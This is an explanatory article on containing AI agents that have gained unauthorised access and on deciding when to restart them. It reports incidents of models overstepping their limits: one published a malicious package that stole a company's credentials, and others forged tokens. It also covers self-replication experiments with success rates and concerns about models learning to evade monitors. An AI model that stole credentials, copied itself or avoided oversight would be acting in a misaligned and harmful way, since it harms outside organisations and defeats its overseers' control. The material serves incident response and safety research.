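The model was taking a hacking test and had been told in its prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The environment was actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The model published the package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it was available for about an hour. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to a collection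 point the model had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

PyPI's security systems, not Anthropic, removed the package automatically. Anthropic discovered the case only when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It began reading transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations whose systems its models had broken into. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

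Stopping the model during that hour would not have stopped the package from spreading. Once PyPI removed it, no new system could download it from there, but the removal didn't affect the systems that had already run it. Anthropic's post leaves at least 14 of the 15 systems unaccounted for in the balance. It doesn't say who owned them, whether anyone told the owners, or what happened to the collection point.

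Anthropic also doesn't explain how it counted the 15. If it counted the systems that contacted the collection point, a machine that ran the code but blocked outgoing connections would be missing from the total.

If the agent's code has spread through a package registry, the operator can ask the registry for its download records, publish the package's name and fingerprint so that machine owners can search for it, and ask each known owner to confirm that the code is gone. If an owner doesn't reply, the operator should record that the code may have survived on that owner's machines and disclose this when claiming containment.

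### Whether agents can copy themselves

A copy of the agent is the most serious kind of derived process, because it can start all the others again. Models are getting better at copying themselves in tests, though so far mostly in easy conditions. In December 2025 the UK's AISI reported that success rates in its tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* also reports the institute's caveats that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world and that there was not yet evidence that they tried without prompting.

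Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole sequence in May 2026 for Palisade Research, an AI safety group (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). They told each model to break into a vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there. Their reported rates leave out runs in which the model refused. The last column below includes those runs, which lowers some of the rates considerably.

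| Model | Released | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not stated | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, because their weights stay with the companies that run them, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights anyone can download, copied itself. In one demonstration it spread from machine to machine three times in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single prompt with no further human help. Air and colleagues then ended the experiment. They point out that responders have to disable every copy to contain such an agent.

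Each target had one simple weakness and no defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved, compared such environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also argued that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would attract attention. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) likewise says that the size of current large models makes secret copying easy to detect, but adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

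Smaller models weaken the argument from size. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether models could spread among household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed it only in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic extrapolates that small models could complete the sequence by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

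*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from the same month, is more cautious and calls the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". It compares two 2025 studies with conflicting results and finds that neither shows a model sustaining itself against realistic obstacles without human help. The review's evidence comes from older models than the ones Air and colleagues tested, but their test didn't include realistic obstacles either.

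An agent may also copy itself as part of its ordinary work. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave agents on a Kubernetes cluster routine goals, such as balancing the load on a service, and tracked the replicas they created. According to Air and colleagues' summary, more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate under operational pressure. Responders should therefore look for copies even when nothing suggests the agent was trying to escape.

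At most companies, a copy of the agent would probably be much smaller than 100 gigabytes. The billing agent sends its requests to a model that another company hosts, so a working copy needs only the scaffolding, the prompt and a key to the model provider's service. O'Reilly's argument doesn't apply to a transfer that small. But the copy has to contact the provider every time it acts. Once the responders have stopped every process on their list, the provider's usage log should show no more requests with the agent's key, including refused ones. If requests continue, a copy is probably still running somewhere. A lack of requests is less conclusive, because a copy could be using another key or a different model.

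## Deciding that containment is established and access can be restored

Responders have to repeat the whole check of credentials and processes until it finds nothing new, because finding one can lead to the other. If a copy of the agent appears in the model provider's usage log, it has a key, and that key may work elsewhere too. Someone may also have used a newly found credential to start more processes.

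### When to stop repeating the check

One pass goes like this:

1. Search for credentials and processes connected to everything on the list that nobody has searched yet.
2. Revoke the credentials and freeze the processes.
3. Probe every system that accepts each credential, once its residual window has closed.
4. Match each process's start to evidence that it ended.
5. Add whatever turned up along the way, including systems nobody knew about, and go back to step 1.

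Most passes need to cover only the new items. The last one has to cover the whole list, because log entries about old items can arrive late. It also has to start late enough. While a token still works somewhere, its holder can use it to create a user account, and a search that finished a minute earlier would miss that account. The final pass can start when the last residual window has closed and the logs have caught up:

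**earliest final pass = latest (revocation time + residual window) + log delay**

"Latest" means the latest result across all credentials on the list. A credential found two hours into the incident can delay the final pass, even if the others stopped working long before.

The team can stop checking when the final pass finds no additional credentials, processes, systems or ways to gain new access, provided that every system rejects the agent's credentials while accepting the control credentials, and every process has been explained.

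The passes may never end if something is still creating new items. If the team closes ten items in one pass and finds fifteen more, another pass of the same kind probably won't help. The team then needs a broader measure, such as disconnecting the whole cloud account or removing a service, as OpenAI eventually did with its package service.

### Whether to freeze or revoke first

With two responders available, one can freeze the agent while the other revokes its credentials. A responder working alone has to choose.

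Freezing first is usually better if the agent runs on the company's own machines and nobody outside seems to have its credentials. Freezing takes seconds, and a frozen agent can't react. A running agent may notice that one system has started refusing it and try another credential. Its program may also crash or restart after a refusal and wipe the memory holding the exact tokens responders need for their probes.

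Revoking credentials first is better after a key has been stolen, because freezing the agent doesn't stop an attacker who has a copy of the key. It is also the only option when the agent runs on a supplier's machines that the company can't freeze, or when nobody knows which machines it is on. Responders should begin with credentials that can produce others, such as refresh tokens and administrator accounts. If they don't know what kind of compromise they have, they can freeze the agent and start revoking immediately afterwards.

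Preserving evidence is a reason to freeze the agent instead of killing it, but a poor reason to leave it running. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop noted that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, so an incident may be hard to reproduce. If responders destroy the agent's memory, they may not be able to recreate it by running the agent again.

Immediate shutdown is better than a freeze when the agent is doing harm that a freeze can't stop quickly, such as deleting files from several machines or attacking another company. It is also better when the agent has administrator rights on its machine and could escape the freeze, unless responders can pause the whole machine from outside.

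Responders should revoke access without waiting to copy the memory, which may take 20 minutes. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by Elastic, a security software vendor, in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Deleting an account can also delete its list of sessions and keys, so responders should disable the account first, then export the list before deleting anything.

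### The billing agent's timetable

The responders handling the billing agent start with six credentials and 11 derived processes on their lists. Two responders can work at once, so they freeze the processes and revoke the credentials at the same time, at 14:00.

| Minute | Time (UTC) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14:00 | The incident lead gives the order. One responder freezes the agent and switches off its restart rule. Another revokes the refresh token, the access tokens and the client secret |
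| 1 | 14:01 | A responder copies the tokens from the agent's frozen memory to protected storage |
| 2 | 14:02 | The document gateway refuses the access token and accepts the control |
| 4 | 14:04 | The team deletes the code-repository key and denies all actions to the agent's cloud role |
| 10 | 14:10 | The code host and cloud storage refuse the agent's credentials. The ledger API still accepts the access token, as expected |
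| 15 | 14:15 | The database administrator moves payroll to its own account, changes the old password and closes the agent's connections |
| 25 | 14:25 | The memory copy is complete. The team kills the agent's processes and confirms that all 11 on the list have ended |
| 35 | 14:35 | **Failed probe:** the main database refuses the old password, but finance's reporting copy accepts it |
| 40 | 14:40 | The administrator changes the password on the reporting copy and closes the connections there. The team exports its log |
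| 66 | 15:06 | The ledger API refuses the access token |
| 80 | 15:20 | **Late discovery:** the reporting copy's log shows that the agent created a timed job on 9 June |
| 84 | 15:24 | The team suspends the job, saves its instructions and deletes it. The instructions contain a key to the company's file-transfer server |
| 90 | 15:30 | The team revokes the key. The server reloads its list of valid keys every 15 minutes |
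| 107 | 15:47 | The file-transfer server refuses the key |
| 120 | 16:00 | The final pass starts |
| 165 | 16:45 | The final pass ends and has added nothing |
| 175 | 16:55 | The finance director signs the containment claim |

The reporting copy is a second database that finance uses for its monthly figures. It has its own list of users, so changing the password on the main database had no effect there. The responders tested it only because the administrator's list of database servers included it. If they had tested only the main database, they would have recorded a refusal at 14:35 and moved on.

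The job copied the day's charges to the file-transfer server every evening at 18:00. It was more dangerous than the password because the database's own scheduler ran it and would have kept running it after the password change at 14:40. The agent had found the transfer key in a settings table that exists only on the reporting copy, so the first search of the main database missed it.

By 15:06, every system on the original list had refused the agent's credentials, and all 11 processes had ended. A team that declared containment then would have lost another day of customer charges three hours later.

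The transfer key determines when the final pass can start. The team revoked it at 15:30, but the server could still accept it until 15:45. Test events had taken up to 11 minutes to reach the logs, so the earliest start was 15:56. The team waited until 16:00.

### The finished claim

The claim that the finance director signs could begin: "On 16 June, between 16:05 and 16:34 UTC, nine systems refused the seven listed credentials. All 12 listed processes have ended, and the team has closed every listed route to new access." It then gives the evidence for each system:

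| System | Credential | Last refused | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Client secret | 16:05 | Issuer's log |
| Issuer | Refresh token | 16:08 | Issuer's log. The team tested it with a temporary client secret |
| Document gateway | Access token | 16:11 | Gateway's log |
| Ledger API | Access token | 16:13 | API's log. The token had expired, and the API doesn't check for revocation |
| Cloud provider's token service | Access token | 16:16 | Provider's log. The token had expired |
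| Cloud storage | Role session | 16:19 | Session expired. The log for 14:10 shows that the deny policy had already blocked it |
| Code host | Repository key | 16:23 | Extract supplied by the code host |
| Main database | Database password | 16:27 | Log file that the agent's account could not open |
| Reporting copy | Database password | 16:30 | Log file that the agent's account could not open. The old password worked until 14:40 |
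| File-transfer server | Transfer key | 16:34 | Server's log |

A control credential worked in every test. A separate list would support the claim about the processes, showing when each one started and ended and which system recorded the end. The claim would also include the reason the agent could not have altered any of these logs.

The exceptions should be as specific as the results. Here there are three:

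- The reporting copy keeps its log for 30 days, but the agent could have used the password for 41. For the first 11 days, the team could only compare the current users and jobs with an old backup.
- The job ran on seven evenings, and someone at an unknown address downloaded two of the files. Revoking the key doesn't get them back.
- The code host supplied an extract, so the team relied on the host's own search of its log.

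The finance director accepts these risks by name until 30 June, when the team must review them. The person who signs should have the authority to keep the agent switched off and should answer for the losses if the claim is wrong. Preferably, this person is not the responder who ran the probes, because after three hours of work that responder will want to finish.

Events that should reopen the claim before its review date include an alert from a planted credential, a database restored from an old backup, and the discovery of another system that accepts one of the seven credentials.

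### Whether anyone can prove a negative

Nobody can prove that an agent has no access left anywhere, since there is always another place to look. But people prove limited negatives all the time. For example, someone can show that there is no dog in a room by looking round it. "The gateway refused this token at 16:11" is also a limited claim, and it rests on something that a responder observed.

The objection is harder to answer for credentials that nobody listed. Responders can sometimes avoid it by replacing every key the agent could have read, or by removing a whole service along with any forgotten accounts on it.

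What remains is a probability. Suppose the team thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent left something else on the reporting copy during the 11 days without logs. Comparing the copy with an old backup would reveal 80% of such changes, and it reveals nothing. The chance that something is there falls to about 5%:

**(0.20 × 0.20) ÷ (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80) ≈ 0.05**

A second search that is equally good and fails for unrelated reasons would bring it down to about 1%. If the second search would miss the same things as the first, it adds nothing. The starting estimate of 20% is a guess, and another team might choose 5% or 50%, so the calculation is mainly useful for deciding whether another search is worth the time.

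Whether 5% is acceptable depends on what the hidden access could do. Most companies could accept it for a database of public prices. For a system that pays suppliers, rebuilding the reporting copy would probably be better.

Even with so many limits, the claim can still be wrong. If the code host accepts the repository key at 17:00 and nothing has changed since the last test, the claim was probably wrong about the code host. If an eighth credential turns up, the list of credentials was incomplete. In both cases the team knows which part of its work failed.

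### What the US agencies advise before a restart

Establishing containment shows that the agent has lost its old access, not that it will behave if restarted, so restoring access is a separate decision. The most detailed official advice on that decision is in the ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026.

Their title uses the term "super intelligence", which may mislead readers. Scientists use the word for AI that is better than people at every conceivable task, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). But an executive order of 29 September requires US agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" and defines it as covering the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so the agencies' term "SI agent" includes the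 billing agent.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they may also apply to companies that deploy agents. The agencies define both an "SI control incident" and a "near-miss". The National Law Review describes a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example could be an agent's failed attempt to make an unauthorised payment.

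The agencies' fairly brief advice on removing access is to revoke the credentials the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and remove code backdoors and hidden communication channels. Revoking only the credentials the agent accessed may not be enough when logs are missing, because the operator can't tell them apart from those it could have accessed. The agencies also advise operators to map, before any incident, the ways an agent could relaunch itself or reopen its access, especially by copying model weights and running the model where nobody monitors it.

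For the restart itself, The National Law Review lists more than a check of monitors and other barriers. Operators should:

- rebuild from verified versions of the model weights, scaffolding code, container images and tool settings
- fix or report any vulnerability the agent exploited
- verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it
- record the decision to restart and the risk that remains

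Senior leaders should approve a restart only if they are satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA.

A replay is a good test of whether the team has fixed the known problem. It works best with the agent's recorded actions, because the model may do something else if the team runs it again. But a replay can't show that the controls would stop a different attack, such as one that uses the new routes OpenAI's agents found after the July rebuild.

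If the incident happened during training, recovery under the practices should also avoid reinforcing the behaviour that caused it or making such behaviour harder to detect. For example, training a model only on runs that the monitor did not flag might teach it to avoid the monitor.

The billing agent's owner can follow most of this advice on a smaller scale. The owner should rebuild the agent from a version it could not have changed and give it a new identity instead of re-enabling the old one. The rebuilt agent could start with read access to the ledger and get permission to save invoices after a week without problems. The team should repeat the ten probes after the restart, in case restarting restored any of the old access.

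### Criticism of the practices

Parnes argues that the practices neglect organisations that other people's agents break into. Parnes reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and Parnes's own tally is probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the practices' main audience. Parnes also points out that under Practice 6.4, AI companies should revoke only credentials "under the organization's control", which leaves the victims to find and revoke the rest.

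The other main complaint is that the four monitoring layers leave out identity records. Parnes is chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company that could gain customers if companies accept this argument.

An employee of BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, came to almost the opposite conclusion in an article the company sponsored. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, the article calls identity the strongest part of the guide, even though the guide rarely uses the word. Both views can be right, because the practices cover limited permissions and revocation while the monitoring list omits the issuer's log.

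The agencies' stated scope answers part of the criticism, because they wrote for the organisations running the tests. They tell those organisations to notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the document also refers to NIST IR 8587, draft guidance on protecting tokens. Companies that use agents have separate advice in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which US agencies published with agencies from four allied countries in May 2026. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* counts more than 100 recommendations in it.

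Scope is a weaker answer for identity records, because the people running evaluations need those records too. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation when they created administrator accounts and forged tokens. Scope also doesn't help a victim that runs no agents and has to wait for a notification. According to Parnes, Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

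SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* makes a related proposal for customers who pay for AI security tests. If an evaluator discovers that it misconfigured a test environment, customers should be able to learn whether their tests ran in it. The evaluator would therefore have to keep a record of the configuration used for every run.

NIST may fill some of the gaps. The report on its May workshop, NIST IR 8621, warns that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its general incident guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunctions. The plans have no deadlines. The workshop report also says "authorization-scoped containment" needs attention. This means containing an agent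 based on what it is permitted to do as well as where it runs.

### Rehearsing the check

CISA urged organisations in November 2026 to practise their response plans regularly and to decide beforehand who is authorised to contain an attack. Many exercises are discussions. For example, In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, described a 60-minute role-play about a failing AI system at NIST's workshop. Such sessions can reveal that two managers each expect the other to approve a shutdown, but not how long a database keeps accepting a revoked password.

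To measure that, a team needs a live rehearsal. It sets up a harmless test agent with one credential of each kind, confirms that they work and sends a regular request with each. The incident lead then gives the order to revoke them, without telling the responders in advance when it will come. One credential's results might look like this:

| Event | Time | Since the order |
|---|---|---|
| The incident lead gives the order | 10:00:00 | 0 |
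| Someone with the right permissions starts work | 10:07:00 | 7 min |
| The console reports success | 10:09:00 | 9 min |
| The system accepts its last request | 10:17:30 | 17 min 30 s |
| The first refusal appears in the log | 10:26:00 | 26 min |

A team that stopped timing when the console reported success would record nine minutes, about half the true time. The table also shows that finding someone with the right permissions took seven minutes. A better on-call list could probably reduce that more cheaply than new software could.

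The longest measured revocation time is more useful than the average, but the next revocation could take even longer. If a team has timed ten similar revocations, the chance that the next one takes longer than all ten is 1 in 11, or about 9%. At least one rehearsal should take place at night or on a weekend, when the database administrator is off duty.

Several things have to exist before an incident, and a rehearsal is a good way to discover that they don't:

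- **Protected credential copies.** Responders need a quick way to copy the agent's tokens from memory. For long-lived keys, the secret store can keep the current and previous versions, provided that the agent can't read them. Every extra copy is something else to steal, so a fingerprint is better wherever it is enough.
- **Control credentials.** Each system needs a valid one limited to a single harmless request. Somebody should test them every month, because a control that expired in the spring makes every probe inconclusive.
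- **Contacts at outside services.** The list should give a name, a telephone number and the proof of identity that the supplier will ask for. A careful supplier won't revoke a customer's keys because a stranger rings up and sounds worried.

Participants in NIST's workshop also wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification and suppliers' responsibilities. A contract could set a time limit for revoking a credential and require the supplier to send log extracts afterwards.

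Sometimes the person to contact is a user. In October 2026 OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, warned some users of its hosted service that their keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had leaked. The leak affected 1.4% of users, and some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. According to Lebanon24's summary of the BeyondTrust article, which discusses the case, only the account's owner can have such a key revoked, through the company that issued it. Even if OpenCode's responders had finished their own work in minutes, they would still have had to wait for thousands of people to read their email.
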